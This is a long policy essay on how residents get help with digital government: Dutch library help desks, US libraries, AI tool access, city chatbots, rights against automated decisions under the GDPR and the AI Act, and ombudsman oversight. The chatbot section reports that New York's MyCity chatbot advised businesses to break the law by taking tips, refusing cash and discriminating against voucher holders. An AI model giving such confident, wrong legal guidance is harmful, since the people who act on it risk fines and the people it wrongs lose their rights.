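A resident with a benefit form due on Friday needs someone to sit with her while she finishes it, and a five-week course on AI would not help her in time. Other residents can manage their forms but can't afford the AI tools they would like to use. Libraries try to meet both needs, though they have much more experience helping people with forms. Cities have also put chatbots on their websites to guide people through public services.

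### At a Dutch information point

Dutch libraries run a national network of help desks called Informatiepunten Digitale Overheid, or digital government information points. They grew out of a 2016 agreement under which libraries helped people with tax returns, because the tax authority was moving its services online. Other national agencies joined, and the first 15 desks opened in July 2019. By autumn 2024 there were 799, including 88 outside libraries, in places such as care centres, supermarkets and town halls. Since 2023 the government has funded them with money it set aside after the childcare benefits affair.

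According to *Informatiepunten Digitale Overheid (IDO's)*, a handbook for municipalities (Van Mil, Uyterlinde and colleagues, 2025), staff can show visitors where to start, which website or app to use and whom to contact. If staff can't help, they try to make an appointment on the spot with an organisation that can. They generally don't help people inside their personal accounts. For example, they will explain how to do a tax return but won't complete it for them.

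Van Mil and colleagues attribute this limit to European data protection law, which they take to mean that staff may not have access to visitors' personal data. However, staff sign a confidentiality agreement and may look over a visitor's shoulder while she is logged in, but only to work out where to refer her and without writing down or copying any details. Some libraries also ask visitors to sign a consent form first.

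Staff could help the woman who applied for welfare get DigiD, the national login, and find the right page. A fifth of all questions in 2023 were about DigiD. After she logged in, the form would ask about her household and savings. She needed the most help at this point, but staff would be expected to leave the answers to her. A helper who went through the form with her might have noticed that the city still had her former partner registered at her address. But many people would not want a library volunteer to know how much they have in the bank.

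Some residents prefer the library because it is not the authority. Van Mil and colleagues note that people may be afraid to ask questions at city hall in case the answers have consequences for them. However, some people who read poorly avoid libraries because they feel uncomfortable in a building full of books, which is one reason libraries have opened desks elsewhere.

Limited opening hours are also an obstacle. In 2023 about half of the information points were open for eight hours a week or less, and only 14% were open for more than 32. Library staff often help people at other times too, and a free national telephone line, the DigiHulplijn, takes the same kinds of questions on weekdays from nine to five.

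### How many people come, and what they get out of it

The library help desks received about 72,000 questions from visitors in 2023 (van Mil and colleagues), 130,025 in 2024 and 164,591 in 2025 (both from *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of KB, the Dutch national library). The increase could mean that more people know about the desks, since the libraries ran a publicity campaign in 2025. It could also mean that online services are getting harder to use, or that staff are recording more of the questions.

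Even the latest figure is small compared with the need. The MP Barbara Kathmann told the Dutch parliament that 4.5 million Dutch people sometimes lose their way in digital government and that 2.5 million of them always do, according to the Staten-Generaal. In the first nine months of 2024, visitors asked about one and a half questions per visit. At that rate, the desks had about 107,000 visits in 2025. Even if nobody came twice, the number of visitors was equal to about 4% of Kathmann's 2.5 million.

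Staff estimated that 54% of visitors in 2023 were over 65 and only 2% were under 25. More than a quarter spoke Dutch as a second language. The most common questions were about how to use a computer, tablet or phone (25%). About 5% of questions were about applying for a municipal scheme, and only 1% were about understanding a piece of information, which suggests that few people bring in decision letters they don't understand.

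There is little evidence about the desks' results. Van Mil and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which visitors felt more confident about dealing with the government online and were glad to have help to fall back on. They also list possible benefits, such as higher income and fewer money problems, but not as measured effects. Since April 2024 libraries have been able to use a questionnaire that asks visitors, among other things, what positive change the help made. This will collect success stories, but it is a poor way to find people who followed the advice and were refused anyway. It would be more useful to telephone a sample of visitors two months later and ask whether they got what they came for.

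Municipalities themselves see gaps. Kaaij, Pilon and Ploum (2026), in *Behoefteonderzoek regierol gemeenten ten aanzien van het lokale netwerk rondom de IDO's*, report on a survey answered by 47 of the 342 Dutch municipalities. They conclude that the information points don't reach enough of the people who need them most, and that many municipalities have little idea whom they are missing. Leaflets and websites don't work well for people who struggle to read, and municipalities make little use of informal networks. Yet only five of the 47 were dissatisfied with their own role in running the desks. The sample is too small and self-selected to represent the country, but the municipalities that answered are unlikely to be the least interested.

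Kaaij and colleagues also found confusion between the information points and the newer government-wide counters, which offer residents more extensive help with several authorities' services in one place. The government was trying these out at 28 locations from mid-2025. Some municipalities send people to the counter instead of the library because residents find the counter more easily. That may help a welfare applicant if counter staff can do more than look over her shoulder, but she has to know the counter exists.

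### What American libraries offer

American libraries do similar work with less national organisation. The Public Library Association, part of the American Library Association, invited all 9,217 US public library systems to take part in a survey between September and December 2025, and 1,896 (20.6%) did (Goek, 2026, *Public Library Services for Strong Communities Report*). The association weighted the answers to represent all US public libraries, but libraries with more to report may have been more likely to respond, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

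The survey found that 77.7% of libraries refer people to social services, but only 14.7% do so formally. Most do it informally, meaning that staff help when asked but the library doesn't plan or advertise the service. This works better for people who are used to asking librarians for help than for those who think of the library as a place for books. The share of libraries that help people file for unemployment benefit has fallen by 12.2 percentage points since 2022. This may only reflect lower demand as the pandemic receded, but the welfare claimant would have wanted this kind of help.

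Technology help is the most common type of library programme for people aged 65 and over. Overall, 70.5% of libraries offer it, but the share varies widely by location.

| Location | Share of US library systems | Share of US population served | Offer technology help for older adults | Offer job-skills programmes for adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 6% | 37% | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| Suburb | 25% | 42% | 81.8% | 31.6% |
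| Town or rural area | 69% | 22% | 65.1% | 18.1% |

The overall figure understates how many people live near this help, because a village library counts as much as a big-city system. If the libraries offering it are typical in size for their area, about 80% of Americans are served by a library system that offers this help. But a city system with fifty branches may offer it at only one of them, and a rural resident whose library doesn't offer it may have nowhere else to get it.

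Goek reports what libraries offer but not how well it works, and notes limited evidence that library programmes for older adults are effective. In open comments, 259 of 1,108 libraries mentioned changing digital needs, often because people lacked the devices or skills to use online services. The survey did not ask whether staff may help with a login or a form. The answer probably varies by library and even by staff member, since the country has thousands of separate library systems.

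### Free use of AI tools

A newer idea is that libraries should give people access to AI tools, as they did with the internet. Anyone with a phone can use a basic chatbot for free, but companies charge for the best versions. Ruiz-Vazquez (2026), in *How Library Science Principles Power Community AI Literacy*, argues that libraries should close this gap. He is an assistant manager at a public library in Austin, Texas, and says that visitors already bring AI questions to library desks, including retired people who want to use AI to understand dense municipal documents.

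San José's new AI centre goes further than most. The city and San José State University run it together in their shared main library. Anyone with a library or university card can drop in and use its computers and AI software, according to SJSU's *Open Lab Hours at AI Center for Civic and Social Good*. The centre also runs free classes. San José Public Library's *City of San José and San José State University Open AI Center* (2026) describes it as serving nearly a million residents, but that is the city's population, not a count of visitors. The city has yet to show who uses the centre and what for.

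SJSU's calendar for the week of 17 August 2026 lists 24 hours of drop-in sessions, all on weekdays and ending by 6 p.m., so someone who works office hours would have had to take time off to attend. OpenAI and Adobe were to provide free workforce training through the centre (Dorsey, 2026, *City of San Jose, SJSU launch public AI center*). The library also gives cardholders free access to Google's career certificates and Google's professional certificate in AI (San José Public Library, *Artificial Intelligence*).

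Osceola County in Florida began building a "library without books" in late 2025, with labs for AI, coding and virtual reality, according to Route Fifty. Neither this library nor the San José centre was designed to help people deal with authorities, though a good AI tool could be useful for that. The welfare claimant could ask a chatbot to explain her refusal letter in plain language, and it might draft an objection in a minute. But the letter mentions neither the program that checked her claim nor her former partner, so the chatbot would have no information about them. At best, it might suggest that she ask for her file.

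Staff at a Dutch information point may not write down a visitor's details, but the visitor can still paste her whole refusal letter, including her name and income, into a chatbot on a library computer. What happens to that text depends on the company and the type of account. Ruiz-Vazquez proposes that libraries check AI tools as they would check a medical reference book, starting with the five that visitors ask about most. A one-page guide to each would explain whether the company trains its models on what people type, what the tool costs, what it tends to get wrong and which tasks it should not be used for. He admits that libraries have no shared standard for such checks and that most companies don't explain in plain language how long they keep data. Libraries could share the work, since the answers don't vary by city.

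### Chatbots on the city's website

Residents can reach public services through a city chatbot, but they may also need help with the chatbot itself. Helsinki's chatbot Hester answers questions about health and social services in several languages at any time of day. It passes users to staff when necessary, but only during office hours, according to Mayors of Europe's *Helsinki*, an admiring profile of the city. A parent with a question on Saturday night can use only the chatbot, which is still more than a closed office would offer, as long as it makes clear when a person will be available.

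Finland's national AuroraAI programme was more ambitious than Hester. It was meant to use AI to guide people through events such as starting school or changing jobs, across the services of many authorities. It ended in 2023 because it was complicated to govern and the authorities weren't ready.

New York took a riskier approach in October 2023, when it launched a chatbot on its MyCity website as a "one-stop shop" for business owners, built on Microsoft's cloud platform. In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY, two news outlets, reported that it was telling people to break the law. It told an employer that he could take a share of his workers' tips. Wilkins's *Fight City Hall* reports that the chatbot also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* reports that the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate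 against tenants with Section 8 housing vouchers, a federal rent subsidy.

Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city changed the warning on the page to call the chatbot "a beta product" and tell people to check every answer, not to treat answers as legal advice and not to enter sensitive information, according to THE CITY (2024). Later the city improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and made visitors accept its limitations before using it.

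The warnings were honest, but they removed most of the reason for having the chatbot. Restaurant owners with a lawyer didn't need it, and those without one had no easy way to tell which answers were wrong. Owners who had to read the official page anyway would have reached it faster with a good search function. They also couldn't safely describe their own situation, so they were likely to get general advice, much as visitors do at a Dutch information point. But a librarian who doesn't know the answer can say so and make an appointment for the visitor with someone who does.

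Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, shut the chatbot down soon after taking office in January 2026. It was gone by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani cited its cost of about half a million dollars as an example of wasteful spending, and StateScoop reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a project meant to bring the city's services together online, which had cost $100 million and was poorly managed, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*.

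The chatbot stayed online for almost two years after the press showed that it gave illegal advice. The Markup and THE CITY found the errors by asking ordinary questions whose answers they could look up. The city could have done the same before launch by having its inspectors and licensing staff write a few hundred questions and check the replies.

### Who is responsible for wrong help?

Wrong help can cause a resident to lose her benefit or a shopkeeper to be fined. Dutch information points reduce the risk by explaining forms without filling them in. The visitor submits the form herself, and the authority will treat the answers as hers. If she loses money because a volunteer misexplained a question about savings, she will probably struggle to prove what he said, especially as staff may not record her details. This is a good reason for libraries to give visitors the advice on a slip of paper,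 which need not contain any personal data.

A chatbot's answers are easier to prove, because a user can save them. In the best-known ruling so far, from February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong explanation of bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and a city that has warned users not to rely on its chatbot is in a stronger position than an airline that gave no such warning. But it would be strange if an authority could invite residents to ask its chatbot about the law and then fine them for acting on the answer.

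### A counter, a telephone or a letter

Every kind of help described so far works better when residents can also turn to a person or a paper form. Some residents will never manage online, even with help, and some can't get a login at all. Others have circumstances the online form doesn't cover, such as a former partner who has moved out and whose new address they don't know. A web form may reject the application until they enter an address, while an official can note that it is unknown. Websites and chatbots also fail sometimes, and offices don't always extend deadlines when that happens.

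The law protects this route unevenly. In France the government can make an online procedure compulsory for some residence permits, but the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled in June 2022 that the government must help people who have difficulty with the procedure and provide an alternative for those who still can't use it. Dutch authorities have had to give residents suitable support in dealing with them since 1 January 2024, but each authority decides what support is suitable. Residents can generally still write to an authority on paper, including to object to a decision. A further part of the act that created the duty of support, planned for January 2026, gives people the right to send official messages electronically, which helps only those who want to go online.

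No law guarantees the library desk itself. Until the end of 2025, municipalities received money that they had to spend on information points. In a July 2025 letter to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025), the state secretary said that from 2026 municipalities would have more freedom over the money and would no longer have a legal duty to maintain an information point. He wanted them to put help wherever it felt natural to residents, in the library or elsewhere.

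The lower house was uneasy about this and asked the government to make binding agreements with municipalities, so that every municipality or region would keep a physical place where people can get help with digital government. In April 2026 the government replied that it was negotiating such agreements and considering whether a law would be suitable in the longer term, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2026). It also allowed municipalities to move the service from the library to another organisation if the quality stays the same. Local choice has some merit, since a community centre may reach people whom a library doesn't. But a resident could enforce a right of her own in court more easily than an agreement between the government and her municipality.

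### Do help desks excuse bad services?

Kathmann called the information points a kind of first aid for digital accidents. One could object that if so many people need this help, the online services should be fixed. The national agencies that helped set up the desks also run the services people struggle with. Van Mil and colleagues count it as a benefit that the desks save authorities money by reducing the number of questions they receive, but an agency that can send confused people to the library has less reason to rewrite a confusing form.

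The objection is fair but doesn't justify closing the desks. People who need help this week can't wait for a better form, and even a good form won't help someone who can't read it or has no computer. Desk staff would also be able to identify what needs repair, because they see people get stuck at the same point day after day. The DigiHulplijn already tells government bodies which of their services people ask about most. Libraries record the subjects of questions at information points, and a fifth of the questions concern one login system, which should interest its designers.

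Whether help desks become an excuse for bad design depends largely on whether the authority listens to desk staff. A city that runs its welfare form on a rule engine could ask the library every three months which questions on the form confuse people, and change them. Of the 47 municipalities that Kaaij and colleagues surveyed, 42 said they funded the information points, but only 12 said they actively communicated with them as providers of digital services.

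## What can a resident demand when software has shaped a decision?

A volunteer at an information point can help the welfare claimant find the right web page, but once the city has refused her claim, she has to rely on her legal rights. Most of her rights under Dutch law are older than AI and apply however the city reached its decision, so she can use them without knowing that software was involved. But she has to meet fixed deadlines, and the rights written for automated decisions or AI may not apply to her.

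### From the letter to the court

Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, a city that refuses a resident's request has to give reasons and tell her how and by when she can object. According to *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), the courts require an authority that uses software to disclose the data and assumptions behind a decision fully, promptly and on its own initiative. A citizen should be able to see which data the authority used and how they led to the decision. The leading rulings, from 2017 and 2018, concerned AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected nature areas.

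By that standard the claimant's letter is inadequate, because it cites an article of law but omits the fact that led to the refusal. But the standard helps her only if she challenges the decision, and no general Dutch rule yet requires the city to mention the program.

To find the fact, she can use Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles her to a copy of the personal data the city holds about her. The city has a month to reply, or three if the request is complicated. The copy should show that the city still lists her former partner at her address. Correcting this may be awkward, because the record is partly about him and the city may have to investigate where he lives before changing it.

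She has six weeks from the date of the decision to file an objection (*bezwaar*) with the city, and she could miss the deadline if she waits for her data first. The safest course is to send a short objection straight away and ask for time to add her reasons later. Objecting is free, and she does not need a lawyer.

An objection has some advantages over a complaint. In the city that uses Avola, a complaint can end up with the caseworker who relied on the program, whereas the official who signed a refusal is not allowed to decide the objection to it. The city must normally offer the resident a hearing and let her inspect the file at least a week beforehand, which may get her the data sooner than a GDPR request. It must then reconsider the whole decision. However, if the new official runs the same program on the same uncorrected record, the program will produce the same answer.

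The city has six weeks to decide on the objection, or twelve if it uses an independent advisory committee, and it can extend either period by six weeks. The period starts only when the time for objecting has run out, so she could wait 24 weeks from the refusal even if nobody misses a deadline. She gets no benefit in the meantime unless she persuades a judge to order a temporary payment. She can also apply again with the correct facts, which a library could help her do, but she should keep the objection going, because a new application may not recover all the money she has missed.

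If the city rejects her objection, she has another six weeks to appeal to the district court. After that she can go to the Central Appeals Tribunal, which makes the final decision in welfare cases. The city must give her and the court the documents relating to the case. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that these include data stored electronically. That case was about the official value of a home, so the accountant with the high valuation could rely on it too. The city need not hand over the full dataset a program uses for everyone unless the person appealing needs it. Verboeket and van den Brink add that she should specify the data where possible, though this is hard for someone who has never seen the program.

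The judge can consider whether the rules behind the refusal are lawful, as far as they matter to her case. But the city's choice to use Avola does not count as a "decision" under the General Administrative Law Act, so the administrative courts cannot rule on it. Anyone who wants to challenge the program itself has to go to a civil court.

### Finland and Michigan

Finland has gone further than the Netherlands in regulating fully automated decisions. Since May 2023 its authorities may issue them only by applying rules that people have written in advance, which excludes models that learn from data. The authority must tell the person that the decision was automated and, unless it granted everything she asked for, let her request a free review. Researchers writing for the Nordic Council of Ministers recommended that Finland's neighbours learn from how it handles liability for automated decisions.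 But the Finnish rules do not apply when an official checks and approves the result, so they would not cover a caseworker who signs whatever Avola recommends.

In the American state of Michigan, the unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits, and when they did not answer, it recorded fraud. They had 30 days to protest, but many had not seen the finding, so the right to appeal was of little use to them. Dutch residents who rarely open their digital mailbox risk missing a decision in the same way.

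### When does advice become an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and national laws that include safeguards. The Dutch parliament has used the last exception to exempt all fully automated decisions that involve no profiling, as long as the authority suitably protects people's rights. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict her behaviour or finances. So a Dutch city could probably let a program with fixed rules refuse welfare claims on its own. Verboeket and van den Brink conclude that data protection law does little to restrict authorities' use of algorithms.

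The word "solely" also weakens article 22 in the claimant's case. Her caseworker signed the letter, so the city can argue that a person made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the score, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

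By analogy with SCHUFA, a program that advises a caseworker might be making the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow its advice. But SCHUFA predicted behaviour, which is profiling. Avola checks facts against rules, so it might fall under the Dutch exemption even if a court accepted that it made the decision. The claimant would also need to show how much caseworkers rely on Avola. The best evidence would be how often they depart from its recommendations, which only the city is likely to know.

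If a decision counts as automated under article 22, article 15 also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice explained what that requires on 27 February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the software had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company could instead show how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

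The city could tell the welfare claimant that the program would have found her eligible if she had been registered as living alone. That one sentence would be more useful to her than the full set of rules. She could ask the city for it even if article 22 does not apply to her, and the Dutch duty to give reasons is a good argument for providing it.

The existing article 22 still applies in December 2026, but the EU may soon change it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing its prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with a more permissive rule. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes the change. An early compromise text among the member states dropped it, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* on the news site netzpolitik.org. Members of the European Parliament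 have tabled more than a thousand amendments to the data protection parts of the proposal, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Several of the AI Act's rules fit the claimant's situation better, because they cover software that helps officials decide as well as software that decides alone. But most of them apply only to systems that the Act treats as high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing eligibility for public benefits and assigning pupils to schools, but not valuing homes for tax.

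These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed many of them because the technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up supervisors, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table shows the European rules that matter most to residents.

| Rule | What a resident gets | Does it cover decision support? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
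| GDPR, article 15 | Her data, and the logic behind an automated decision | Her data, yes; the logic, only if the advice counts as a decision | In force |
| GDPR, article 22 | Protection against decisions made by software alone | Only if the official relies on it strongly | In force; changes under negotiation |
| AI Act, article 50 | Notice that she is dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Not about decisions | In force since 2 August 2026 |
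| AI Act, article 26 | Notice that a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about her | Yes | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, article 27 | A study of the system's effects on fundamental rights before an authority first uses it | Yes | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, article 49 | An entry in a European database when an authority uses a high-risk system | Yes | Not postponed, but of little use before 2 December 2027 |
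| AI Act, article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes | Not postponed, but of little use before 2 December 2027 |

The EU postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk, but not the articles on registration and explanation in the last two rows. Until that section applies, it is hard to see how anyone could insist on either right.

Residents may have to wait much longer if an authority already uses a system. The high-risk rules apply to systems in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs a welfare model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore have until August 2030 to start telling claimants about it.

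The only new duty that already applies is to tell people they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it covers chatbots whatever their level of risk, and the provider has to build the notice into the system. A shopkeeper would learn from the notice that a chatbot is answering his question, but not whether the answer is right.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* will probably help refused claimants most. It lets a person demand an explanation of a decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The software need not have acted alone. But in Springlex's copy of the text, a recital, one of the explanatory notes that open the Act, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Recitals don't bind courts,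 though judges use them to interpret the law. A city could therefore argue that its caseworkers treat the program as one source among several, and the resident would again have to prove how much they relied on it.

A decision-support system on the high-risk list can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for an official's assessment. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to tell exempt systems from high-risk ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), but it has until August 2027 to publish the guidelines that the amended Act requires.

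If a court decides that Avola is not AI, the claimant will gain nothing from the Act in 2027 or in 2030.

### The school places in Gothenburg

In spring 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm for the first time to allocate school places, which officials had previously done with spreadsheets. The program was simple and did not learn from data. When the city posted the results online on 30 April, many parents were baffled.

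One of them was Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who studies digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg. She tells the story in a chapter of Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025). The program had split her son's class between eight schools. It had assigned four children from the same block to four different schools, and about a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, to schools across the river, a journey by tram, bus and boat.

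Swedish law requires a city to give children a place at the school their parents choose, unless this would deprive another child of a place at a nearby school. If places are short and the city ranks children by distance, it must use the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software measured distances in a straight line, so a school across the water was treated as close. It also gave too little weight to parents' choices.

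Each mistake led to others, because a child wrongly sent across the river took the place of a child who lived near that school, who then had to go elsewhere. This makes the number of affected children hard to determine, since many different allocations would have been lawful. According to Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), where Kronblad presented the case, the program made 12,000 placements and put more than 1,000 children in the wrong school. Kronblad wrote in an article for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS, 2025) that about 700 of them finished lower secondary school there.

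At first, the city corrected only the most obvious cases. In early summer 2020 the school authority admitted breaking the city's rule that no child should have to go to a school more than eight kilometres from home, and it offered to help the 450 children affected. It made no such offer to children wrongly placed in a school seven kilometres away, and it did not run the allocation again.

In March 2021 the city's auditors reported that the school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the program's developers about the straight-line distances. Some school addresses in the system were also wrong. The person who formally made the decisions had not looked at them. Officials had made only a few spot checks before publishing the results, partly because the authority feared that staff who saw individual placements might be tempted to change them.

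### Why Kronblad lost

Kronblad sued in May 2020, before the auditors began to report. She asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court to rule that the code and the city's use of it were unlawful, not to move her son. Such a ruling would have cancelled every placement and forced the city to start again. She argued that the decisions were fully automated, and Swedish law did not allow municipalities to fully automate such decisions until July 2022. She also argued that the program ignored parents' wishes and measured distance wrongly.

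She asked the city for the algorithm in about twenty emails. The city never sent it and never formally refused, so she worked backwards from the placements, using statistics to show how the program must have reached them.

The city replied that the program was only decision support and that it had done its best to follow parents' preferences. It offered no evidence for either claim, and the court did not ask for any. Since the parties disagreed about the facts, the court held that Kronblad had to prove that software, and not municipal officials, had made the decisions. Her analysis of the results was not enough, and only the city had the code she needed.

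The appeal court refused to hear the case. While Kronblad was asking the Supreme Administrative Court to take it, the auditors' report came out and supported her main points, so she submitted it as new evidence. The Supreme Administrative Court also declined, without giving reasons, as it is entitled to do. No court examined whether the program was lawful.

Kronblad is both the losing party and the main researcher on the case, so her account of the court deserves some caution. Courts usually expect whoever makes an allegation to prove it, and cancelling 12,000 placements would have disrupted the plans of thousands of children who were happy with their school. But the risk of disruption is a reason to choose the remedy carefully, and the court never reached that question. Swedish administrative courts have a duty to investigate, so the judges could have asked for the code. They could also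 have shifted the burden of proof to the city, as Swedish courts sometimes do when only one side has access to the evidence. The auditors, who did have access, found the main faults within a year.

Because the program was described as "decision support", the city did not have to show that an official had considered any individual child's placement. It later emerged that the person responsible had considered none. A Dutch court might have ruled differently, since Dutch authorities have to disclose the data and assumptions behind their decisions. The AI Act lists assigning pupils to schools as high-risk, but it would probably not have helped, because the program only followed instructions people had given it. Kronblad compares the program to a transparent box wrapped in black paper, since its workings could be understood but were hidden.

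She proposes that authorities should have to prove that their systems are lawful, and that courts should be able to review the code as well as individual decisions. The first change would help more people. Judges would need experts to read code, and the code alone would not have revealed the wrong school addresses, which were in the data. A city that had to prove its system was lawful would have to produce both the code and the data. Some cities would spend time defending good systems, but a city that has tested its program properly should already have most of the evidence.

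### One appeal at a time

Parents in Gothenburg who appealed against their child's placement could at best win a place for that child. The program would measure distances the same way, and families who did not appeal would keep their wrong placements. Because the number of places was fixed, moving one child could push out another. The parents who appealed were likely to be those with the most time, confidence and knowledge of the law.

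A parent who sees only her own letter knows her address, the schools she chose and the school she got, which gives her little reason to suspect a general error. The Gothenburg parents found the pattern because they knew each other and could compare results. People who have been refused welfare are much less likely to know anyone else in the same position, and may not want to talk about it.

In other ways, welfare errors should be easier to correct. Cities have no fixed number of benefits to hand out, so paying one person does not mean refusing another. Once Avola's operators find that a type of record is often wrong, the city could find and reopen every refusal that relied on it, without waiting for objections.

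Individual appeals can fail in large numbers for the same reason. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents could go to court, but from 2012 the highest administrative court for these cases held that judges could not consider whether the authority's demands were proportionate. It changed its position in 2019.

A collective lawsuit can challenge the system itself. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch program that combined data from many authorities to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A coalition that included a large labour union took the state to court, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court*. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, and the judges held this against it because they could not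 check its claims about how SyRI worked, whereas in Gothenburg the city's secrecy had counted against Kronblad.

Unlike her, the coalition included organisations with lawyers and money, sued in a civil court that could review the whole scheme, and did not have to show that SyRI had wronged any particular person. But its victory came six years after SyRI became legal in 2014, and did not get anyone a benefit payment. Michigan's claimants did get some money after the state's supreme court allowed them to seek damages in 2022. The state agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after the false accusations stopped.

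The welfare claimant can't wait that long for her rent. She should lodge her own objection within six weeks, and if she suspects that others have the same problem, she could tell a union or a claimants' organisation, which can look for similar cases and sue if necessary. The city's objections staff could find those cases much faster, because they handle all the files. But the procedure requires them only to decide the objection in front of them, not to check whether the city has refused anyone else because of the same mistake.

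## Can an ombudsman investigate an AI system on residents' behalf?

Officials deciding an objection look at one file. An ombudsman can ask the city for a hundred files, find that forty of the refusals rest on the same kind of outdated record, and recommend that the city reopen those forty cases. But somebody first has to give the ombudsman a reason to investigate, and residents can hardly report a fault in software they don't know about.

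### From complaint to investigation

Few complaints to an ombudsman lead to a full investigation. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand), who oversees municipalities as well as ministries, receives about 5,000 complaints a year. His legal staff first check whether the law allows him to take a case, then whether he is likely to achieve anything for the person who complained. The outcomes below come from Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Processing of the complaint*, except for the second share, which is the remainder after subtracting the others.

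| Outcome | Share of complaints | Common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| He rejects the complaint on formal grounds | About 1 in 5 | The person has not yet used other complaint bodies, or has missed the one-year deadline |
| He decides not to take up the case | Roughly 1 in 4 | The issue is minor, the complaint is unclear, or the person can easily go to court |
| He helps in another way | About 2 in 5 | The authority has not yet considered part of the complaint, so he sends it there |
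| He closes the case after a limited investigation | About 1 in 10 | The documents cannot settle the facts, or the authority has already corrected the mistake |
| He investigates in detail | About 1 in 20 | He expects to make a difference |

By these figures, about 250 complaints a year get a detailed investigation. The Ombudsman usually puts written questions to the authority, asks for the file and lets the complainant comment on the reply, sometimes over several rounds. Authorities must give him the information he wants and tell the truth. But he works only from documents, without interviews or searches, so he can't resolve factual disputes that the documents leave open. Dutch ombudsmen, by contrast, can summon witnesses and enter buildings.

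The welfare claimant would probably not be one of the 250. In Denmark, as in the Netherlands, she would have to use the ordinary appeal route first, and the ombudsman would most likely forward her letter to the authority. That can still help. The Danish Ombudsman sometimes forwards a complaint because the authority ought to explain its decision more fully, and the fuller explanation might be the first to mention her former partner. But he closes his case when he forwards a complaint, so he won't learn that an old address caused the refusal unless he asks the authority for its reply.

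The Danish Ombudsman writes to explain why he has closed a case, but the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen (Justitieombudsmannen, or JO) don't give individual reasons when they decide not to look further into a complaint, according to JO (2026). Someone who complains about an automated decision therefore can't tell whether the Ombudsmen found nothing wrong with the software or never looked at it.

### Why authorities usually comply

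The Danish Ombudsman cannot change a decision, but he can criticise the authority and ask it to reopen the case and decide again. The authority is free to refuse, though his office says that in practice authorities always follow his recommendations.

One reason authorities comply with an ombudsman's recommendations is probably that he chooses his cases. By the time he recommends anything, he has read the file, heard the authority's side and dropped the complaints he thought were unlikely to succeed. Compliance is also fairly easy, because the authority makes the new decision itself and may reach the same result for better reasons. Refusing can be embarrassing, since an ombudsman reports to the parliament or council that oversees the authority. A Dutch authority that rejects a recommendation also has to explain why.

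These reasons are weaker when a whole system is at fault. Reopening one refusal may take a caseworker an afternoon, but reopening every refusal since the city installed a program could cost a great deal, and the aldermen would have to admit that they had approved a faulty system. The Danish record of full compliance is therefore weak evidence of how a city would respond to a recommendation on that scale.

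### What an ombudsman would learn about Avola

De Troya and colleagues examined what would happen if the claimant's complaint did reach an ombudsman who wanted to know how Avola works. They were looking for ways the safeguards around the program could fail.

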